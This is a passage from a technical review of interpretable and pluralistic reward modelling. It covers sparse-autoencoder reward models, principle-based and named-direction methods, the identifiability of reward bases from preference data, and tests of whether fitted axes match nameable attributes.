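Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a method called SARM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text, and discard the layers above that one. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. For the eight-billion-parameter model, that is 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active for a given response. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features, with weights learned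 through ordinary Bradley–Terry training on preference pairs.

GPT-4o then describes each feature based on texts that activate it. A feature it links to harmful advice has a negative weight, and one it links to ethical considerations has a positive weight. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged. But the researchers needed preference pairs from a labelled safety test to find this safety feature.

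The largest version of the model performs well, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2 compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model of similar origin. Replacing its trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, and two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. It is less certain that a person can interpret the reward. An explanation of one score may involve up to 192 features, and some labels in the paper's examples fit loosely. The feature for derogatory and offensive content was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar, and the one for ethical considerations was active on a polite offer to answer further questions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also keep training the layers below the encoder after fixing its weights, so a feature may no longer represent what it did in the original model. The descriptions come from the finished model, which helps, but the paper's case studies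 do not measure how faithfully they describe the features.

SparseRM starts from published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, select the 128 features that are more often active for chosen responses than for rejected ones by the widest margin, and the 128 with the widest margin the other way. They measure how far a response's internal state lies along each of these 256 directions, and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The labels therefore determine which directions the method uses. On three narrow tasks, its accuracy was close to that of several alternatives:

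| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the selected ones, so high accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. The selected directions did have a small advantage over the full internal state when the reward models filtered training data for a chatbot. With Gemma-2-9B, the resulting chatbot scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF using the selected directions and 78.7% using the full internal state. SparseRM is best understood as a reward model that trains under 1% of the usual number of parameters. Because its last step is a non-linear network, its score is not a sum of separate rewards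 that someone could inspect one at a time.

### Starting from written principles

The other route begins with language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, is the forerunner, and it uses embeddings only to group similar sentences. Constitutional AI trains a chatbot on a constitution, a list of written principles. The inverse problem is to find a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

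A language model first reads preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain them. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each of these predicts the choices, and returns the best. The results are readable because they are written in words. They do not include a reward direction, so a language model must apply the principles to predict the preference for a new pair.

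Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with their own ten leading features on each of five datasets. When each method was tested in a separate regression, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both were included in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question directly and specifically, and missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. The comparison comes from the developers of the feature method, who note that broad principles and specific features can complement each other, since some of each remained significant in the joint regression.

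### From imagined reasons to directions

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also begin with language, but they attach a direction in embedding space to each description. They used one language model, Qwen3-32B, for all the language tasks, and a separate model that produces embeddings with 4,096 numbers. There are five stages:

1. Sample 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones.
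2. Ask the language model to imagine a large and diverse group of people choosing between the options, and to give five reasons for choosing each one. The reasons must be general, such as a preference for slow-building tension, and must not mention the particular options.
3. Have the model merge the 1,000 resulting reasons into about 50 themes, and then condense the themes into K dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
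4. For each dimension, have the model compare many pairs of options and decide which has more of the quality. Ask twice, with the order reversed, and keep only consistent answers. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these answers into a score s for every option.
5. Find the direction v in embedding space that best predicts the scores, by minimising ∑(s − vᵀφ)² + α‖v‖² over all options.

None of these stages uses human choices. The K directions form a reward basis like LoRe's, except that they are fixed in advance and each has a name. Fitting the reward to a person then means estimating K signed weights.

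Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to moral dilemmas, films, wines and chatbot responses. Example dimensions include privacy for the dilemmas, emotional depth for films, oak influence for wines and conciseness for chatbot responses. They measured how much of the variance of the difference vectors each basis covers, and compared this with the same number of principal components, which by definition cover as much as possible:

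| Domain | Options | K | Variance covered | Share of what K principal components cover | Expected for K random directions among the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 3% |
| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 10% |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 15% |
| Chatbot responses | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 31% |

The last column is not in the paper. The embeddings of N options vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, however many coordinates they have. The fitted directions lie within the space the embeddings span. K random perpendicular directions within the part that varies would cover K/(N − 1) of the variance on average. Compared with that average, the basis for dilemmas does well, the one for wines is barely better than random, and the one for chatbot responses is much worse.

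Part of the reason is the fitting method in stage 5. Like Bradley–Terry training, it gives low-variance directions more weight than a simple comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring options would. With 50 responses and 4,096 coordinates, the fit can also match almost any set of scores, so it is doubtful whether the 15 directions would carry over to other responses.

The 15 dimensions for chatbot responses also overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate an independence measure, which is 1 for a dimension uncorrelated with the rest and near 0 for a redundant one. It averages 0.54 for chatbot responses and between 0.84 and 0.90 in the other domains. The chatbot dimensions include practicality, actionability, efficiency and conciseness, and practicality has an independence of 0.38.

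A basis with low coverage could still predict choices better from little data if the variance it leaves out is unrelated to preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with people in two of the four domains.

### Two experiments with human choices

The researchers preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. Each study had three groups. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two also saw three statements that the model had inferred from it, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The second group could keep or remove each statement, and the third could change it on a five-level scale.

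For a person with difference vectors z, the method calculates the K coordinates u = Vᵀz, where the columns of V are the named directions. It then finds the weights w that minimise

−∑ log σ(uᵀw) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards w̄, the weights implied by the person's edits. Without edits, μ is zero. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the rest.

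| Domain | Group | People | Compared with | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain with the settings used during the experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Choices only | 153 | 10 random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 |
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | 146 | Named directions, no edits | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas | Five levels | 151 | Named directions, no edits | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
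| Films | Choices only | 152 | 10 random directions | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Films | Keep or remove | 151 | Named directions, no edits | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Films | Five levels | 146 | Named directions, no edits | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) |

The main gains use values of λ and μ that the researchers selected on some participants and tested on others. The last column uses the values from the live study, which pulled the weights more strongly towards the edits. The named directions help with either set of values, but most of the benefit of editing depends on using the selected ones.

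One choice out of 20 is five percentage points, so the named directions correctly predicted one or two more choices per person than random ones. Editing had modest effects. The gains, divided by their standard deviation across participants, were 0.39 and 0.17 for dilemmas, and −0.08 and 0.24 for films. Learning curves suggest that edits help less as choices accumulate.

Ten random directions are a weak comparison because on average they capture about 0.2% of the variance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A further analysis, outside the preregistered hypotheses, compared the named directions with ten principal components, which are a stronger baseline. The named directions covered roughly half as much variance but predicted better on dilemmas and about as well on films. This is the paper's best evidence for readable dimensions, because it shows that capturing less variance need not reduce accuracy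 when each person supplies only 20 choices.

Participants also compared two written profiles of their own preferences, one with their edits and one without. They preferred the edited profile in both domains, and more strongly for films. But among people who could only keep or remove statements about films, the edits did not improve accuracy. People may prefer the edited profile because they recognise their own corrections in it. Their preference is a good reason to offer editing, but it is weak evidence that the profile describes how they choose.

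Neither experiment involved chatbot responses, the domain that matters most for reward models. The only evidence for that domain is its coverage and independence figures, which were the worst of the four domains.

### Who chooses the names

Both routes use a language model to name dimensions, but at different points. Movva and colleagues find a feature before naming it. A feature that GPT-5 cannot describe well drops out of the analysis, although it may still influence people's choices. In *From Weights to Words*, a reason that Qwen3-32B does not generate cannot become a dimension. This second route seems more likely to miss embarrassing or socially undesirable motives, such as the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena, because the model has to generate them as reasons someone might give.

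The wording can also build in a judgement. For chatbot responses, the low end of "structure" is "chaotic", and the low end of "clarity" is "ambiguous, jargon-heavy, or difficult to understand", which few people would ask for. Such dimensions could still serve as criteria that most people share, but they are poor candidates for explaining how people differ. For example, Movva and colleagues found a preference for paragraphs over lists in 18% of annotators, which the "structure" scale would record as a preference for chaotic responses.

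The checks on the names also rely heavily on language models. GPT-5-mini tests descriptions that GPT-5 wrote, and Qwen3-32B scores options on dimensions that it proposed itself. Two models from the same family may share a misunderstanding and so agree on a wrong description. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared their fitted directions with concept vectors, which can change with the choice of texts, and found cosines between 0.56 and 0.83. But both calculations use the same scores from Qwen3-32B, so agreement between them is not evidence that the scores are right. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the labelling model's biases and were not checked against an outside list of attributes. A simple way to check for these biases would be to have people score a sample of the options on each dimension.

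## What comparison data can and cannot determine about the axes

Naming an axis is of little use if another fit to the same data could return a different one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The individual functions in a reward basis are usually not identifiable, however many comparisons people make.

### Many bases with the same predictions

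Let V be a matrix whose K columns are the functions in a reward basis, so that a user with weights w has the reward head Vw. Take any K × K matrix R that has an inverse, and replace V by VR and w by R⁻¹w. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw.

Every user keeps the same reward head, so no prediction changes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* concludes from this that numbers calculated from single columns of V are meaningless when weights can have either sign.

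Ana and Ben show what this means in practice. Let the two columns be brief, (1, 0), and formal, (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which rewards text that is brief and formal, and (−0.71, 0.71), which rewards text that is long and formal. The weights change to match:

| User | Brief | Formal | Brief and formal | Long and formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 | −0.71 | 2.12 |

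Comparing the short, casual response from the earlier example with the long, formal one gives z = (0.6, −0.6). The original functions score this difference 0.6 and −0.6, and the rotated ones score it 0 and −0.85. With either basis, Ana's reward difference is 0.6 and Ben's is −1.8. No comparison could favour the original basis, in which Ana and Ben agree about formality and disagree about brevity, over the rotated one, in which they disagree about both functions.

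R can rotate the columns, stretch them, or tilt them towards each other. It has K² free numbers, or 64 for a basis of eight functions. A penalty on the squared sizes of V and w rules out most of these changes but still allows every rotation.

The data can still determine each user's reward head, the average head and the differences between users. They also determine the subspace that the columns span if users' heads point in enough different directions. Ana's choices alone would fix only the direction (2, 1), and the second column could be anything. Within the subspace, a column can point anywhere, so its cosine with a brevity concept vector could be 1 in one basis and 0.71 or 0 in another.

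### Assumptions that pick out axes

Methods that report individual axes have to add an assumption, and two reasonable assumptions can pick different axes for the same people. Suppose there are four equally common users with reward heads (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each of them likes or dislikes brevity, and likes or dislikes formality. The last column of this table is worked out from the geometry and doesn't come from a paper:

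| Assumption | What it requires of people | Axes for the four users |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular axes, ranked by variance | Tastes are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts | No answer, because all perpendicular pairs tie |
| Simplex weights, with a user at every corner | For each function, somebody's taste consists of that function alone | No answer, because a triangle with users at its corners leaves one user out |
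| Sparsity | Each person cares about few functions | Brief and formal; long and formal |
| Statistical independence | Knowing one taste tells you nothing about another | Brief; formal |
| Varimax rotation of the users' weights | Each weight is either large or close to zero | Brief and formal; long and formal |

Perpendicular axes work well for Ana and Ben. Their average head is (0, 1) and their deviations from it are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the leading axis is brevity. But if tastes for brevity and formality vary equally, and people who like one are even slightly more likely to like the other, the leading axis lies exactly halfway between the two. The method also requires the criteria to be perpendicular in embedding space, and there is no reason to expect that of, for example, brevity and bullet points.

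LoRe's simplex weights narrow the choice of basis but don't guarantee identifiability, although *Reward Basis Decomposition* describes its loss as the drawback of dropping them. Even with simplex weights, several pairs of functions describe Ana and Ben exactly. The pair is unique only if we also assume that some user is at each corner, and the functions are then Ana's and Ben's own heads. For a corner to represent a single criterion, a user would have to care about nothing else, which is hard to believe of brevity or correctness. Estimation makes this worse because the most extreme estimated heads will often belong to the users with the fewest comparisons, so noise may determine where the corners are.

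Sparsity recovers brevity and formality if most people care about only one of them. The four users in the table care about both, so describing them takes eight non-zero weights on those axes but only four on the rotated axes. The sparse solution groups people with the same or opposite overall taste instead of separating the qualities they care about. (The sparse autoencoders of Movva and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that two responses differ in only a few ways.) Varimax, a rotation long used in factor analysis, maximises the variance of the squared entries in a table of weights, so it tends to favour the same axes as sparsity. *Reward Basis Decomposition* recommends applying it to the principal axes of the users' deviations when interpretable axes are needed. This removes the dependence on R and makes the axes reproducible for a given set of heads, but it does not ensure that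 they are criteria people actually apply.

Independent component analysis looks for axes on which users' weights are statistically independent. Here it picks the unrotated axes, which most readers would want. On the rotated axes, the four users' weights are uncorrelated but not independent, because anyone with a non-zero weight on one axis has a zero weight on the other. The method fails when tastes go together, as political and religious ones often do, or when more than one taste follows a normal distribution. Two independent normal tastes with equal variance form a round cloud of users, which looks the same after any rotation.

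Held-out accuracy can't show which assumption is right, because all these axes can come from rotating or rescaling one fitted basis, in which case they make the same predictions. The evidence has to come from something other than the choices, such as people's explanations of them.

### What anonymous votes leave open

So far, the data have included who made each choice. Without that information, even the distribution of reward heads may be out of reach. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof for the case in which each person makes one choice between two responses. Suppose half the population has the reward head β and the other half has −β. For a pair with difference vector z, the share who prefer the first response is

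½σ(βᵀz) + ½σ(−βᵀz) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair of responses splits the vote 50–50, whatever β is. A population that is indifferent to everything produces the same votes.

The camps don't need to be equal in size. If 60% of people have the head β and 40% have −β, the vote share on every pair is 0.4 + 0.2σ(βᵀz), the same as if 20% had the head β and 80% tossed a coin. More generally, by the same symmetry of σ, anonymous choices between two options depend only on how many more people hold each taste than hold its exact opposite.

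This is less damaging when people agree about something. Ana and Ben both like formality, so they are not exact opposites. The pooled head, (0, 1), matches their pooled votes on pairs that differ in only one quality. But when one response is both a unit briefer and a unit more formal, it wins 61% of the pooled votes, while the pooled head predicts 73%. With enough pairs of this kind, Ana and Ben's disagreement would be detectable even in anonymous data.

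Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the only preference information in the data is the probability that one response beats the other, for each prompt and each pair of responses that people compare. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. Independence is likely to fail when, for example, somebody writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

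No set of scores reproduces Ana and Ben's pooled votes. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, averaged over the pairs that people compared. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when no scores could fit the data, and by 2.8 points when some could.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the Borda-count result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that anonymous choices may not reveal the average reward applies when rewards can take any form. If rewards are linear, comparisons between nearly identical responses would in principle reveal the average head, because σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4 for small t. But such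 choices are nearly random, so this would take a huge number of comparisons.

### Three options, repeated questions and ties

Adding a third option can distinguish opposed camps from indifferent raters. Suppose raters choose among a short, a medium and a long response, spaced one unit of brevity apart, and half of them give brevity a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry rule to several options, the short and long responses each win 44% of the votes and the medium one wins 12%. If all raters were indifferent, each response would win a third.

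Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues, which makes this general. With infinitely many people who each choose once from at least three options, the choices determine the whole distribution of reward heads under these conditions:

- Rewards are linear in known features of the responses.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.
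- The options' features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- People's tastes are independent of the options they see.

Real preference data meet these conditions only roughly. A finite collection of texts cannot vary continuously in all 4,096 directions of an embedding. Whenever people write their own prompts, their tastes are also related to the options they compare, since religious users probably ask more questions about religion. Linearity matters too, because in the example with three lengths, a group whose ideal length is in the middle would raise the medium response's share and could make two opposed camps look like indifference.

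Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who chose phrases from a personality questionnaire. The users had one of three personalities. The first two were exact opposites and made up 30% of users each, and the third made up the remaining 40%. Each user made one choice. An algorithm then sorted users into types and trained a separate language model for each type. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality:

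| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Inferred types, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Inferred types, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option helped with the opposed personalities and slightly hurt in the other case. Even with three options, the models were far less accurate than they could be with known types. A choice from three options contains more information than a choice from two, so the improvement may not come entirely from identifiability.

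Recording who made each choice can also resolve the ambiguity. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's reward head has only one solution if that person compares enough varied pairs. The pairs must provide as many independent difference vectors as the head has numbers, or only K with a shared basis. The calculation also needs the person's choice probability for every pair, not just a single answer.

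*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers one pair of responses and makes no assumption about the form of the reward. It distinguishes three reasons for a 50–50 vote: everybody is unsure, two groups have lasting and opposite preferences, or people see a tie but the survey forces them to choose. A lopsided vote is almost as ambiguous. If a vote for one response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, a 70–30 vote is compatible with any variance between people's average answers from 0 to 0.84. It is also compatible with up to 60% of answers being hidden ties.

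Asking some people the same question twice determines τ. If D_diff is the chance that two different people disagree, and D_same is the chance that one person gives two different answers, then

D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

When a pair differs by one unit of brevity, two people drawn at random from an equal mix of Anas and Bens disagree 50% of the time. Each person contradicts their own earlier answer 21% of the time, so τ is 0.58. If everyone tossed a coin, both figures would be 50% and τ would be zero. Letting people abstain then reveals the share of ties.

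The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their taste. People who remember their earlier answer will probably repeat it, which makes noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that satisfied their assumptions. In those simulations, distinguishing the three situations from anonymous binary votes alone was hardly better than chance, and was reliable only with both repeated questions and abstentions. τ also describes disagreement about a single pair, so finding an axis would still require connecting many pairs.

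### Qualities that never vary

Suppose all the responses Ana compares are equally formal. Every difference vector has the form (b, 0), so her weight on formality does not affect wᵀz. The heads (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −5) fit her choices equally well. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only the directions of a reward head that affect reward differences. Training still produces a weight for each of the other directions. That weight will be zero if training penalizes large weights. Otherwise it stays at its starting value, because each training step moves the head only along observed difference vectors. A zero weight is therefore not evidence that Ana is indifferent to formality.

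Two qualities that always vary together cause a similar problem. If briefer responses are always more formal by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of Ana's two weights, which is 3, so a head of (0, 3) would fit them equally well.

Small datasets inevitably leave some directions undetermined. LoRe's PRISM experiment had so few training pairs that the two responses in every pair were identical along at least 1,600 perpendicular directions. Weak variation is also a problem. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which for linear reward heads is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is low if the training pairs hardly vary in some direction that matters for the test responses. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it gives no guarantee when connectivity is zero.

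Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity in real data by training linear heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback. Reddit comments from SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78.4% accuracy, while the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%, despite lower connectivity than SHP. The researchers attribute this to larger reward differences, which is plausible, but four datasets are too few to test the explanation.

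For qualities that people care about, the best evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), by the team that collected Community Alignment. It gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a chatbot hardly ever produces the religious reply, no annotator can choose it, and the dataset contains nothing about this preference.

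Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose from four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most of the prompts tested one of two axes that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with survival, meaning economic and physical security. People's choices spread widely along both axes in every country. The researchers also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores.

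Sampling several responses from one model did not improve coverage much. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that emphasised survival. Coverage also did not rise steadily with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They implement it with a prompt that asks one model for four responses representing diverse values. Although the prompt doesn't mention the two axes, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

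They then tested whether the additional variety makes preferences easier to learn. For the opening prompts from PRISM, they used three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the Llama model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers one end of an axis, and they fine-tuned chatbots on its choices. Chatbots trained on either of the first two sets beat the original model on the chosen value only about half the time, while those trained on the negatively correlated samples won roughly 70–90% of the time.

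GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, and it agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time on one axis and 78% on the other. Using the same judge for all three datasets makes the comparison between them fair, so the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of responses can hide a preference. It doesn't show how strongly real annotators hold these preferences, because none took part.

With this remedy, the axes that emerge may partly reflect how the model that writes the responses varies them. If its traditional answers also tend to be warmer or longer, the data will not fully separate these qualities either. On the other hand, annotators for Community Alignment choose from four responses at a time, which satisfies the theorem's requirement of at least three options. Splitting each choice into unconnected preference pairs loses this advantage.

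### Different directions, similar scores

*Reward Basis Decomposition* measures how much of this matters in practice. It split the 941 Community Alignment users with at least 100 preference pairs into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. Changing V to VR cannot affect a population direction, so rotation ambiguity does not affect this measurement.

The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of 68°. This is far above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.03 of zero, but the angle is too large to call them the same axis. Even so, their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. On the second half's held-out pairs, the direction from the first half was 67.0% accurate and the second half's own direction was 67.2% accurate.

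Two coordinates are enough to reproduce this pattern. The reward heads (1, 0.68) and (1, −0.68) have a cosine of 0.37. If the variance of the difference vectors is 11 times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the heads' scores have a correlation of 0.92. The heads have opposite weights on the second coordinate, but the responses differ so little along it that this has little effect on the scores. Something similar probably happened with the Community Alignment users, across many directions along which the responses vary little. Fitting the same data from ten random starting points gave an average cosine of 0.9999, so the instability comes from the sample, not the training procedure. A description of the population direction based on the vector itself, such as its cosine with a concept vector, could therefore change substantially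 with a new sample of users, even if the ranking of responses stayed almost the same.

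## Whether the axes match attributes that people can name

Rotation can give the columns of a reward basis any meaning, but principal components and the population direction are definite directions, so it makes sense to ask whether they correspond to safety, humour or other attributes. Researchers have tried to answer this in three ways, and each can confirm a wrong name:

- Measure accuracy on preference pairs chosen to test one attribute. A direction will also score well if it follows something that regularly accompanies the attribute, such as a chatty tone in pairs about humour.
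- Calculate the cosine between the direction and a concept vector. Texts written to be high in a concept may differ from the low ones in other ways too, and the vector includes all these differences.
- Read the examples or sparse features that match the direction most strongly. Texts with similar embeddings tend to resemble one another, so the examples at the far end of an arbitrary direction may also have something in common.

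### Accuracy on named categories

Luo and colleagues tested 100 heads from their principal component analysis on the categories of RewardBench and RPR. This table gives the accuracy of the best head in each category, with the head's number in brackets. Heads are numbered from 0, so head 0 is the first component.

| Category | Gemma: trained head | Gemma: best component | Llama: trained head | Llama: best component |
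|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.944 | 0.950 (0) | 0.983 | 0.986 (0) |
| Difficult chat | 0.467 | 0.660 (3) | 0.684 | 0.695 (3) |
| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 (0, 8) | 0.868 | 0.886 (0) |
| Reasoning | 0.759 | 0.821 (32) | 0.912 | 0.923 (0) |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9, 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
| Narrative quality | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
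| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7, 37) |

The numbers rank variance within one network, so head 3 in Gemma and head 3 in Llama need not have anything in common.

The most impressive result is that of Gemma's head 9 on humour. The reported accuracies are consistent with a category of 84 pairs, of which head 9 got 81 right and the trained head got 58 right. Luo and colleagues conclude that the heads are diverse and interpretable.

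However, they chose the best head for each category using the same pairs on which they report its accuracy, so some heads could have won by luck. The 100 heads are 50 components and their reverses, so each component counts in whichever direction scores higher. If all 50 components were guessing on 80 pairs, the best would still be right about 64% of the time, and it would exceed 68% in only about one case in 20. The best RPR scores are all well above 68%, so lucky guessing cannot explain them.

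But chance accuracy is too weak a baseline, because the pairs in a category resemble one another. If the chosen response is nearly always the funnier one, the difference vectors share a common part, and any direction that happens to point partly the same way gets most of the pairs right. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect can be. Each difference vector in a category can be written as m + e, where m is the category's average and e is the rest. If e is normally distributed and ρ is the length of m divided by the typical length of e, a random direction has an accuracy of about Φ(ρg), where Φ is the normal distribution function and g is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With 50 random directions, each with its sign chosen to give the higher accuracy, the best one would be right on about 89% of pairs if ρ is 0.5, and 99% if ρ is 1.

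The fair comparison for head 9 is therefore with the best of 50 random directions, chosen in the same way, but Luo and colleagues do not report that result. The closest result they report is 0.907 on humour, for a weighted combination of 100 random heads whose weights they set using five labelled humour pairs. Head 9 probably beats the best random direction, but the margin may be much smaller than its margin over the trained head.

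Even if a head scored best on an attribute in a fair comparison, that would not be enough to name the head after that attribute. An axis for humour should do well on humour and be nearly useless for unrelated attributes. Head 9 also ties for first on user-friendliness, so it could just as well be an axis for informal tone, which would help with both jokes and friendliness. Head 12 is the best on both narrative quality and linguistic creativity. In the Llama model, head 37 leads on creativity and ties for first on humour. The full table of 100 heads by nine categories would show which heads are specific to one attribute, but the paper lists only the top heads in each category.

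The case for a safety axis is even weaker. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that one vector may correlate strongly with safety. In both models, head 0 has the best safety score, but it also has the highest overall accuracy. Gemma's head 8 ties with it on safety, but neither beats the single trained head. If head 0 matches any attribute that people can name, it is general quality.

They also point out that most successful heads have numbers below 40, and take this as support for ranking directions by variance. But if there are only 50 components, four fifths of them have numbers below 40 anyway.

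Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each head represents, and they leave this to future work. The names in the table refer to test categories.

### Attributes that use the same heads

They also compared the attributes with one another. For each category, head i gets a weight proportional to exp(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its average Bradley–Terry loss on the category's pairs. Each category therefore has 100 weights, and the correlation between two categories' weights shows whether the same heads suit both.

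In the Gemma model, narrative quality correlated strongly with both humour and linguistic creativity (about 0.87 each). Scientific rigour correlated negatively with chat (−0.46) and narrative quality (−0.35). Many other correlations were within 0.1 of zero. Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes are redundant and that scientific rigour may conflict with other preferences.

The 0.87 counts against separate names, because it means the heads that suit storytelling also tend to suit humour and creativity. The suggested conflict is less convincing, because the trained Gemma head scored 0.881 on scientific rigour and 0.944 on chat, so a single direction can score well on both.

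The correlations mainly reflect the test categories, not the axes. Because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t for any number t, the ratio of a head's weight to its reverse's weight is exp(m), where m is the average lead of the chosen responses along that head. The list of weights mostly records these average leads, so comparing two categories' lists is close to comparing their average difference vectors. Another set of perpendicular axes covering the same space would probably give similar correlations. If the chosen responses tend to have livelier prose in both the storytelling pairs and the humour pairs, the two categories will have a high correlation whether or not any axis represents storytelling or humour.

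Luo and colleagues also plotted the head weights for RewardBench. The weights for chat were concentrated on the first few heads, while those for safety and difficult chat were spread more evenly. If one head stood for safety, its weight should stand out, so the more even spread suggests that no single head does.

### Cosines with concept vectors

A concept vector allows a more direct test because researchers choose the attribute first and then measure how far the axis points towards it. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues apply this test to the population direction from Community Alignment. They had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 550 pairs of responses covering 11 concepts, with one response in each pair high in the concept and the other low. A concept vector is the average embedding of the high responses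 minus that of the low ones. Their baseline was 10,000 random directions, whose cosines are mostly within 0.03 of zero.

The embeddings come from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with its own pretrained head. The table gives the cosine of each concept with the population direction, with what remains of this direction after removing its overlap with the pretrained head, and with the pretrained head itself:

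| Concept | Population direction | After removing the overlap | Pretrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.042 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.408 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.362 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.394 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.457 |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.401 |
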